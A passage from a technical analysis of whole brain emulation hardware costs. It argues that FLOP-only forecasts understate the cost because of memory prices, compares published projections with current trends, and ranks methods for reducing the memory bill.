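The factors depend heavily on the starting price of memory. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) reports that TrendForce's central scenario puts the first broad fall in DRAM contract prices in early 2028, so a project that buys before then should expect to pay close to $26 or more. If the price then fell back to the equivalent of a $2 start, the level 4 factor on the post-2010 trend would be about 18 in 2035 and 180 in 2045. The factors also depend on how fast arithmetic gets cheaper.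 With a $26 start, Epoch's confidence interval for that pace gives a 2035 factor between about 90 and 660.

The level 4 memory bills are also a lower bound for running in real time, because they cover bare DDR5 chips, which are too slow for that. If HBM costs three times as much as DDR5, as it probably will over the long run, the amount by which the factor exceeds 1 triples.

The choice of arithmetic price causes a separate error. At the general 32-bit rate, level 5 needs 9.2 million Rubins, or about $370 billion, so a forecast that uses the 16-bit price is 40 times too low even ignoring memory. Level 4 arithmetic at the 32-bit rate costs about $310 million, more than the memory. Omitting memory then makes the level 4 forecast only 1.7 times too low, unless the program skips idle synapses.

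### Buying memory and arithmetic together

Most buyers of HBM have to buy whole accelerators, so their cost is

cost = number of accelerators × price of one

where the number is the largest of the counts needed for arithmetic, memory and bandwidth. The price of the accelerator appears in both the full cost and the FLOP-only forecast, so it cancels. Setting bandwidth aside, the understatement factor is then the ratio of processor counts worked out earlier.

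For level 4 on Rubins, the FLOP-only forecast is too low by a factor of about 110. It gives 250 GPUs at $10 million, but holding the emulation in memory takes 28,000 GPUs at $1.1 billion. For level 5 the factor is exactly 1, because the 300,000 Rubins that supply the arithmetic come with 86 PB of memory, more than eight times what the emulation needs. The $260 million in the table above is therefore an overestimate for a buyer of accelerators in 2026.

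The level 4 factor then changes only as accelerators change. It will be about 140 in 2035 if their bytes per FLOP/s decline as slowly as they did from the H100 to the Rubin, and nearly 700 if their bytes per FLOP/s fall by a third every two years.

Memory is also a growing part of what an accelerator costs to make. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 and 63% at the end of 2025. Total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. If HBM prices rise by 122% in 2027, as TrendForce forecasts, and nothing else changes, an accelerator with that mix of components will cost 77% more to make. Passing the full percentage increase on to buyers would cancel almost a year and a half of the 49% trend. Epoch's price series ends in 2025, so it doesn't include the forecast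 rise.

The price trends for memory and arithmetic can't be independent, at least for accelerators with today's balance of the two. On Epoch's trend, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s should cost $210,000 in 2035. Rubin accelerators with that much arithmetic carry 72 TB of HBM, which alone would cost $1.3 million at three times the post-2010 price of DDR5. So if memory stays expensive, either arithmetic will get cheaper more slowly than 49% a year, or chip makers will have to put much less memory beside each unit of arithmetic. A slower trend would make FLOP-only forecasts too optimistic even for compute-bound emulations. Accelerators with less memory would suit compute-bound emulations, but a memory-bound emulation would need more of them.

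### Fewer synapses and event-driven updating

The level 4 factor depends on the number of synapses, the bytes stored for each and how the program updates them. The next table varies all three, using the $26 price in 2026 and the post-2010 trend for 2035. The event-driven rows assume one spike per second per neuron and 10 FLOP per spike arrival.

| Version of level 4 | FLOP/s | Memory (PB) | Memory bill, 2026 | Factor, 2026 | Factor, 2035 |
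|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, as printed | 10¹⁸ | 8 | $208 million | 28 | 220 |
| Roadmap, multiplied out | 10¹⁹ | 8 | $208 million | 3.7 | 23 |
| 170 trillion synapses, 8 bytes each | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 | $35 million | 28 | 220 |
| 170 trillion synapses, 32 bytes each | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.4 | $140 million | 110 | 890 |
| Event-driven, 10¹⁵ synapses, 8 bytes each | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 8 | $208 million | 2,500 | 20,000 |
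| Event-driven, 170 trillion synapses, 32 bytes each | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 5.4 | $140 million | 7,200 | 59,000 |

The smaller synapse count cuts the projected cost by a factor of six but doesn't change the factor by which the FLOP-only forecast understates it. The 32-byte record that allows for learning roughly quadruples that understatement factor.

The factor of 3.7 for the multiplied-out roadmap figure leaves out bandwidth. Reading every synapse at every step would take 417,000 Rubins at a cost of $17 billion, compared with $100 million for the 2,500 that supply the arithmetic.

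Event-driven updating removes that problem and nearly all of the arithmetic, which makes a FLOP-only forecast much less accurate. Going from the printed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to 1.1 × 10¹⁶ lowers the forecast from $7.7 million to $84,000, a ninetyfold saving. The true saving is under 4%, because the memory still costs $208 million. Using the general 32-bit rate instead of 16-bit prices raises the arithmetic cost to $3.4 million, but the forecast is still too low by a factor of about 60.

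The largest factors depend on the assumption of 10 FLOP per spike, and a synapse that learns probably needs more. At 100 FLOP, the factor of 7,200 in the last row falls to about 1,000, but the forecast misses about $140 million in either case. Once the arithmetic costs almost nothing, that amount is more informative than the ratio.

### Whether published projections include memory

The 2008 roadmap does include separate dates for memory. The table compares when Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy enough of each resource with the years that current trends give. Their arithmetic dates are ranges, from the year given by their supercomputer trend to the year given by their trend for ordinary computers. The new memory dates use the post-2010 trend with starting prices of $2 and $26. The new arithmetic dates use Epoch's 16-bit price and the corrected level 5 figure.

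| Level | Memory, 2008 estimate | Arithmetic, 2008 estimate | Memory, current trend | Arithmetic, current trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2019 | 2019–2042 | 2043–2058 | 2031 |
| 5 | 2019 | 2033–2068 | 2044–2060 | 2049 |
| 6 | 2029 | 2044–2087 | 2072–2088 | 2072 |

In the 2008 projections, memory became affordable before arithmetic or at the same time at every level. At level 4, memory is now projected to become affordable 12 to 27 years after arithmetic. At levels 5 and 6, it becomes affordable at around the same time as arithmetic or later. Using general 32-bit arithmetic would delay the arithmetic dates by about nine years, even if it improved as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. For level 4 that gives about 2040, close to the roadmap's cautious date of 2042. The roadmap's arithmetic estimate has therefore held up quite well, but its memory estimate has failed.

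*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) drops memory. It runs 100,000 times, each time drawing random values for its uncertain inputs, including the level of detail, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, the future course of computing prices, and the time that scanning and neuroscience will take. In each run, an emulation arrives once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. The median arrival date is 2064, and hardware is the last to be ready in 56% of runs.

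In a footnote, Sandberg explains that the model uses only processing requirements because storage would very likely be sufficient many years earlier, which followed from the roadmap's dates. Omitting storage probably has little effect on the median date, because Sandberg centred the level of detail on detailed electrophysiology, where arithmetic accounts for most of the cost. It matters more for runs that draw a level close to 4. Sandberg notes that a better model could treat storage and processing separately, but would have to estimate how their future prices are correlated. The HBM inside accelerators is one reason to expect a correlation.

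Carlsmith deliberately leaves memory out. On Epoch's trend, the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in his central estimate costs about $7,700 at the end of 2026. The memory for level 4 costs $35 million even at the low count of 1.4 PB, more than 4,000 times as much. His figure is for matching what a brain can do, and it therefore can't serve as the price of an emulation. Carlsmith also mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 TB needed to store the synaptic weights of a brain simulation, so the program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

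Schons includes memory, at least implicitly. The estimate of 20,000 GPUs for a human brain is based on 1 to 3 PB of memory and about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Meeting the memory requirement would take 12,500 to 37,500 H100s, and the arithmetic would take 10,000 at their peak 16-bit rate, so 20,000 is within the range for memory and twice what the arithmetic needs. Schons doesn't project how the price of those GPUs will change.

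The 2026 memo that supplied the count of 170 trillion synapses goes furthest. It works through event-driven updating, learning and lower precision, and concludes that memory capacity determines the number of GPUs. It estimates that each emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the central figure of 20,000 comes to $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The memo then estimates how many emulations the world could run by dividing the global stock of "H100-equivalents" by 20,000. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, so this works only while new chips have about as much memory per FLOP/s as the H100. That is still roughly true of the Rubin, but if the ratio resumes its earlier decline, the method will overestimate the number of emulations.

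### Scanning costs and the number of copies

Zanichelli and colleagues argue that the main barrier to better brain emulations is a lack of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. They compare the falling cost of wiring diagrams with a $100 billion budget for a human brain, which is a little over $1 per neuron. If they are right, an error in the price of memory may seem hardly worth correcting.

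Leaving out memory makes little difference to the projected cost of the first emulation. The memory for level 4 costs $208 million as DDR5, or 0.2% of $100 billion, and the whole machine costs 1.1% if bought as Rubins. A FLOP-only forecast would put the total at $100.01 billion instead of about $101 billion, an error much smaller than the uncertainty in the cost of the scan. Schons expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s, and the memory would cost about $9 million by 2045 if prices follow the post-2010 trend.

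The machine would make up a larger share of the total if scanning became much cheaper. The 2026 memo estimates that an optimised setup could scan a human brain for around $4 billion, and Schons calculates that a $1 billion wiring diagram would require costs to fall to one cent per neuron. The $1.1 billion of Rubins would cost more than a quarter as much as the $4 billion scan, and slightly more than the $1 billion one.

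The lack of data also makes the understatement factor uncertain, because it ranges from 1 to thousands depending on which level of detail an emulation requires. Leaving memory out of the forecast doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it amounts to assuming that the required level is 5 or above.

The number of copies changes the conclusion most. If a scan costs S and the hardware for each running copy costs C, then

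cost per copy = S ÷ n + C

for n copies running at once. With a $100 billion scan, the hardware costs more than the scan once there are about 90 copies on Rubins, or about 460 on DDR5 if running at a twentieth of real time is acceptable. With a $10 billion scan, it takes nine copies on Rubins.

A FLOP-only forecast would therefore badly mislead someone planning many copies. At the forecast's $7.7 million each, $10 billion of hardware would run 1,300 emulations, but $10 billion of Rubins would run only nine. The same error affects estimates based on data centres. Epoch's dashboard lists the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is enough for 1,500 level 4 emulations at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s each, but if its chips have as much memory per FLOP/s as the H100, it has room for only 15.

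In Sandberg's model, overshoot is the number of emulations that $1 million could run when the first one arrives. A large overshoot would mean a sudden supply of cheap digital workers, or emulations running far faster than people. Overshoot is below 1,000 in the densest part of the results, but it reaches billions in some runs of the model, mostly when neuroscience or scanning arrives last and computing has had decades to get cheaper.

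Memory prices rule out the largest of these numbers for any emulation that has to store its synapses. In 2064, the model's median year, 8 PB would cost $30,000 to $400,000 on the post-2010 trend, depending on whether the price starts from $2 or $26. A million dollars would then buy the memory for 2 to 32 emulations, or for 15 to 190 with the low count of 1.4 PB.

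## Reducing the memory bill, and what each saving costs

The costs so far assume that the emulation keeps a full record of every synapse in fast memory. For a level 4 emulation that can learn, the middle estimate is 32 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses, or 5.4 PB. This memory would cost about $140 million as DDR5 chips at the October 2026 contract price, or about $750 million inside 18,750 Rubin GPUs. Programmers and chip designers can reduce this cost in several ways, but nearly all of them involve trade-offs.

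### Fewer bits per synapse

Simulators usually store each variable in 32 bits, although the measured size of a synapse carries fewer than five bits of information. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, simulated a square millimetre of cortex with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. They used seven bytes per synapse: four for the strength, one for the delay and two for the address. When they stored strengths in 16 bits, reducing the total to five bytes per synapse, the network's activity still matched a run on NEST, a standard simulator for ordinary processors.

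Two bytes are enough for the address because each group of processor cores handles the incoming synapses of only a few hundred neurons. A GPU that holds millions of neurons needs longer addresses, and it also needs an index to find the synapses that belong to an arriving spike. How far a programmer can compress the two together depends on how predictable the wiring is. If a neuron connects to k of n possible targets, chosen at random, the best possible code takes about

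bits per synapse ≈ log₂(e × n ÷ k)

where e ≈ 2.718. For 2,000 synapses spread over 86 billion neurons, this gives 27 bits, compared with 37 for a plain address. A program can get close to 27 by sorting the synapses on each processor by sending neuron and storing the gap between one sender and the next instead of the sender's full number. Local wiring compresses much better. In the model of a square millimetre of cortex, each neuron has about 3,900 targets among 77,000 neurons, so the formula gives about six bits.

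The table applies random-wiring addresses and shorter variables to the 32-byte record.

| Part of the record | 32-bit variables | 16-bit variables | 8-bit variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 32 bits | 27 bits | 27 bits |
| Strength | 32 bits | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Two short-term variables | 64 bits | 32 bits | 16 bits |
| Four long-term plasticity variables | 128 bits | 64 bits | 32 bits |
| Total per synapse | 256 bits | 139 bits | 83 bits |
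| 170 trillion synapses | 5.4 PB | 3.0 PB | 1.8 PB |
| Cost as DDR5 chips | $140 million | $77 million | $46 million |

The 16-bit column looks achievable. IBM researchers fitted a rat-sized cortex model, with 442 billion synapses that could learn, into 8 TB, or about 18 bytes per synapse. The 8-bit column is more speculative, because 256 values may be too few to represent the small changes that occur during learning. A program can compensate by rounding at random. If a change is a tenth of a step, the program moves the strength by a full step one time in ten, so the average change is correct. This adds noise to every synapse, and nobody knows how much noise an emulated brain would tolerate over months of learning.

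Compressed wiring is also harder to change, because inserting one synapse into a tightly packed list means rewriting its neighbours. This adds to the difficulty of creating and removing synapses during a run on many GPUs, which Golosio and colleagues leave to future work.

The program can store some variables once per neuron instead of in every synapse's record. Under the simplest spike-timing rule, one of these is how recently the neuron fired. The short-term variables depend on when the sending neuron fired, so the program could also store them once per neuron if all of that neuron's synapses followed the same rule. That would save another 1.4 PB from the 32-byte record, or $35 million. But real neurons often have some synapses that weaken under repeated spikes and others that strengthen, depending on the type of target, and the emulation would lose that difference.

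### Regenerating connections instead of storing them

Procedural connectivity replaces stored synapse records with a short rule and a seed. A pseudo-random number generator produces the same sequence every time it starts from the same seed, so if a modeller draws each neuron's targets, strengths and delays from such a sequence, the program can discard them and draw them again whenever the neuron fires.

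In October 2005, Eugene Izhikevich used this method to run a network of 10¹¹ neurons and almost 10¹⁵ synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. At eight bytes per synapse, the network would otherwise have needed 8 PB. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days, according to Izhikevich's website as quoted in the blog post *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*. That is a slowdown of 4.3 million, though Sandberg and Bostrom give 4.2 million. According to the web page *large brain simulations*, the network used the anatomy of a smaller model but not its plasticity.

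Later hardware made the technique practical. Knight and Nowotny (2020), in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, note that a stored synapse typically takes at least 32 bits, so the macaque visual cortex model, with 24 billion synapses, would need about 97 GB. They ran it on a single GPU by regenerating the synapses instead of storing them. Borfitz (2021), in *Desktop PCs Supercharged to Rival Pricey Supercomputers*, reports that simulating a second of activity took 7.7 to 8.4 minutes, compared with about 12 minutes on a rack of an older IBM supercomputer. The newest supercomputers were faster, but Knight estimated that they used about ten times as much energy.

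Feng and colleagues measured the saving in CerebroSim on 0.78% of the brain's regions. Dropping index entries for neurons with no local targets cut memory use to 65% of the original. Regenerating the synapses as well cut it to 21.8%, with little effect on running time. If the same fraction applied to the low count of 1.4 PB, the memory bill would fall from $35 million to under $8 million.

Regenerating synapses from a seed does not work for a scanned brain, because a scan measures connections that no short rule produces. A 64-bit seed can select at most 2⁶⁴ different networks. At 27 bits per synapse, the wiring of one human brain takes about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ bits to write down, so the number of possible wirings is about 2 raised to that power, and almost none of them has a seed shorter than the wiring itself. Sandberg and Bostrom made the same point when they called Izhikevich's method "rather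 ill suited for brain emulation". Learning causes a second problem, because regenerating a changed synapse from the seed would restore its old strength, so the program has to store the new one.

Regeneration could still help where the scan failed. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that large damaged volumes might have to be filled with generic neurons and connections based on statistical models. A program could regenerate these instead of storing them, at least until learning starts to change them. The saving would be proportional to how much of the brain the scan missed, so it would be small if the scan was good.

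The compression formula limits how far memory can be reduced if the wiring is random. At 27 bits per synapse for the wiring and five for the strength, 170 trillion synapses take about 0.7 PB, or $18 million of DDR5. Going lower would require finding patterns in real wiring, and local connections are the best reason to think they exist.

### Cheaper memory for quiet synapses

An event-driven program accesses each synapse's record only about once a second, so most of the speed that makes HBM expensive goes unused. This suggests keeping neuron states and the busiest synapses in HBM and moving the rest to slower memory.

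LineShine, the supercomputer that ran CerebroSim, already has both HBM and DDR5, and the programmer can choose which data go in each. Feng and colleagues found that spikes were delivered most slowly when the synapse records and their index were both in DDR5. Moving either one into HBM sped up delivery, and moving both sped it up most.

How much a mixed machine saves depends on how unevenly neurons fire. Suppose HBM holds a fraction f of the records, and those records receive a fraction s of all spike arrivals. DDR5 alone runs 32-byte records at a fifth of real time, so the mixed machine runs at about

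speed = 0.2 × (1 − f) ÷ (1 − s)

until HBM itself becomes the limit. If the busiest tenth of the synapses received half of the arrivals, the speed would be 0.36 times real time. The machine would need about 1,900 Rubins and 4.9 PB of DDR5 server modules, for roughly $230 million, compared with $750 million for Rubins alone. Reaching real time with the same tenth in HBM would require those synapses to receive 82% of the arrivals. The program would also have to move records as neurons became more or less active, which adds traffic that this estimate leaves out.

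Flash is the next step down in price. High-bandwidth flash, which SanDisk proposed in 2025 and SK Hynix has since helped develop, stacks flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM. Ma and Patterson list a 512 GB stack as having the same read bandwidth as an HBM4 stack, 1,638 GB per second. About 10,600 of these flash stacks would hold 5.4 PB.

Flash delivers at least 4,096 bytes per read, which limits one stack to 400 million separate reads per second. The stack would hold 16 billion synapses, each needing a read about once a second, so the emulation would run at 1/40 of real time. With the eight-byte records of the low count, it would run at 1/160.

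A programmer could avoid the wasted reads by storing all of a neuron's outgoing synapses together. Each spike would then require reading about 64 KB, or 16 full pages, and flash bandwidth would allow the emulation to run at more than three times real time. However, the program would have to send a separate message to each target neuron, because the targets would be on other processors. With eight flash stacks per processor, each processor would have to receive about a terabyte per second, more than four times what a Rubin's network connection can take in.

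Writing is a harder limit, because a flash cell wears out after roughly 1,000 to 100,000 rewrites, depending on its type. A synapse's short-term variables change with every spike, and each 4,096-byte page holds 128 records. At about one spike per synapse per second, a program that saved every change would rewrite a page about 128 times a second, wearing out even the most durable cells in about 13 minutes. Ma and Patterson recommend high-bandwidth flash for data that rarely change, such as the weights of a finished AI model.

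In an emulation that learns, only the address in each synapse's record changes slowly enough to keep in flash. Moving the addresses there would free 0.7 PB of DRAM and save at most $18 million, before counting the cost of the flash. An emulation with fixed synaptic strengths could move the strengths to flash too, but the many small reads would still be a problem.

Flash is much better suited to storing paused emulations. About 1,300 ordinary flash cards of 4 TB each could hold one, and reading it back at 4 GB per second per card would take about 17 minutes. Two emulations could then take turns on one machine, a day at a time, at half the hardware cost each. Each would miss half of its days, which may matter more to the emulations than to the machine's owner. Each swap rewrites the cards only once, so even cards that last only 1,000 rewrites would work for more than two years.

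### Sharing between copies

Copies of the same emulation can share one stored set of wiring, and one set of synaptic strengths too if learning doesn't change them. AI companies already do this with language models, where many conversations use one set of weights and each has its own working memory.

If the copies share S bytes and each also needs its own P bytes, the memory cost per copy is

cost per copy = price per byte × (S ÷ n + P)

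for n copies. The table uses the $26 contract price, 170 trillion synapses with 32-bit variables, and 100 bytes for the state of each neuron.

| Type of emulation | Shared | Separate for each copy | One copy alone | Each of 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strengths, no short-term changes | 1.4 PB | 0.009 PB | $36 million | $0.6 million |
| Fixed strengths, with short-term changes | 1.4 PB | 1.4 PB | $71 million | $36 million |
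| Learning synapses | 0.7 PB | 4.8 PB | $140 million | $124 million |

Sharing data between copies cuts the memory cost of the simplest emulation by a factor of 60, but that emulation can't form memories. If the synapses can change, copies can share only the addresses, which saves about 12%. That saving shrinks over time because the copies grow and lose different synapses.

Sharing saves more memory in simulators that store more fixed data. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (Li, 2026) describes brian2-atlas, a simulator that uses 20 bytes per connection in fixed arrays. At that rate, 170 trillion synapses would take 3.4 PB, and copies with fixed strengths could share all of it.

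Sharing saves memory capacity but not bandwidth, because copies that are thinking about different things read different records. The 1.4 PB for the simplest emulation fits on about 4,700 Rubins, whose memory could deliver spikes for about 16 copies in real time. Running more copies at that speed would require more processors, even if the memory had room for them. With 16 copies, the cost would be about $12 million per copy, compared with $190 million for one copy alone. The table's $0.6 million figure applies only if the copies run very slowly, since 100 copies sharing one set of DDR5 would each run at about a thousandth of real time.

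A learning copy could also store only its differences from a common original. If 1% of its synaptic strengths had changed, it could list them in about three bytes each, or 5 TB in total. This would work well for copies that have just started or that run for an hour and are then deleted. For long-lived copies, the saving would depend on how quickly their synapses diverge from the original's, and on whether the program can also avoid storing the variables that control learning. Neuroscientists don't know enough about either to estimate the cost.

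### Processors in or beside the memory

Another approach is to put processors in or near the memory. Ma and Patterson distinguish processing in memory, where small processors sit on the memory chip, from processing near memory, where the processor is on a separate chip close by. They estimate that processing in memory provides 5 to 10 times the bandwidth of standard memory for the same power, and processing near memory 2 to 5 times.

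Neither design reduces the number of bytes that an emulation needs. Putting processors on the memory chip leaves less room for data, and these chips sell in smaller volumes than standard DRAM, so they cost more per gigabyte. An event-driven level 4 emulation on Rubins already has more bandwidth than it needs, so extra bandwidth would save nothing.

The benefit would come from making ordinary DRAM fast enough. DDR5 server modules could hold the 5.4 PB for about $170 million, but the emulation would run at a fifth of real time. If designers could give DDR5 five times the bandwidth at little extra cost, the buyer would no longer need $750 million of Rubins. That large saving is a guess, because nobody sells such a product for this purpose and Ma and Patterson's estimates are for bandwidth per watt, not per dollar.

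Spreading a brain over such chips would also be difficult. Each small processor handles a block of 32 to 64 MB, and 64 MB holds 2 million synapses at 32 bytes each, about as many as 1,000 average neurons have. An emulation would need about 85 million blocks, and one neuron's synapses could be spread across as many as 2,000 of them. Ma and Patterson found that dividing AI models into such small pieces was too hard to do in software, and they prefer processing near memory, where a piece can be about a thousand times larger.

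Schöfmann and colleagues kept all of the memory on the processor. They used Graphcore's IPUs, chips that give each core its own fast memory, to simulate the square millimetre of cortex at a record 22.7 times real time. This took four IPUs, the fewest that could hold the model, and using eight slowed the simulation to 15.6 times real time. At four IPUs per 300 million synapses, a brain's 170 trillion synapses would need about 2.3 million IPUs. The simulation used about 13 billionths of a joule each time a spike reached a synapse, so delivering one spike per second to every synapse in a brain would take about 2 megawatts, if the larger system were equally efficient. The AI chip makers Cerebras and Groq began with similar designs, but Ma and Patterson report that both later had to add external DRAM because AI models had outgrown their on-chip memory.

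Neuromorphic chips have the same capacity problem and usually restrict the model as well. Loihi and TrueNorth limit the precision of synaptic strengths, the range of delays and the behaviour of neurons. BrainScaleS-2 has room for 131,072 synapses per chip, so the square millimetre of cortex would need more than 2,000 chips and a human brain about 1.3 billion. A human brain would still need about 1,300 of Intel's much larger Hala Point machines. *Researchers Demo "Almost Unlimited" Brain Simulations Running at Supercomputer Speed* quotes the developers of procedural connectivity on GPUs, who hope for neuromorphic hardware that regenerates connections. Such hardware would suit random networks but would not help with a scanned brain.

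### Ranking the savings

The table ranks the methods by how much they would probably save on one level 4 emulation that learns, taking into account how strong the evidence is that they work. Savings are relative to a cost of $140 million for DDR5 chips or $750 million for Rubins.

| Method | Likely saving | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit variables and compressed addresses | $63 million on DDR5, or about $340 million on Rubins | 16-bit fixed strengths work for 300 million synapses; learning synapses at about 18 bytes each work at rat scale |
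| Ordinary DRAM beside HBM | Up to about $520 million on Rubins, at about a third of real time | Human-scale runs on mixed machines; sorting synapses by activity is untested |
| 8-bit variables | A further $31 million on DDR5, or $165 million on Rubins | No test with learning at this scale |
| Processing near memory | Up to $580 million on Rubins, if DRAM became fast enough | AI chips only |
| Sharing between copies | About 12% per copy with learning, far more without | Routine for AI models, not for brain models |
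| Flash for addresses | At most $18 million | High-bandwidth flash is still in development |
| Regenerating connections | Almost nothing for a scanned brain | Works at human scale for random networks |

The first method is the safest because it works on any machine and the memory it saves does not depend on how neurons fire. Regeneration has the longest record of successful runs but ranks last because all those runs used networks that no one had to measure.

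These savings overlap, so a buyer can't add them up. For example, compressing the records leaves less data to move into cheaper memory. With 8-bit variables, the whole emulation would fit on about 6,100 Rubins for $245 million, and a mixed machine might bring that closer to $100 million. The DDR5 alone would cost $46 million, while the arithmetic for the same event-driven emulation costs about $20,000 at 16-bit prices. A FLOP-only forecast would therefore still be too low by a factor of about 2,300, compared with 7,200 before compression.
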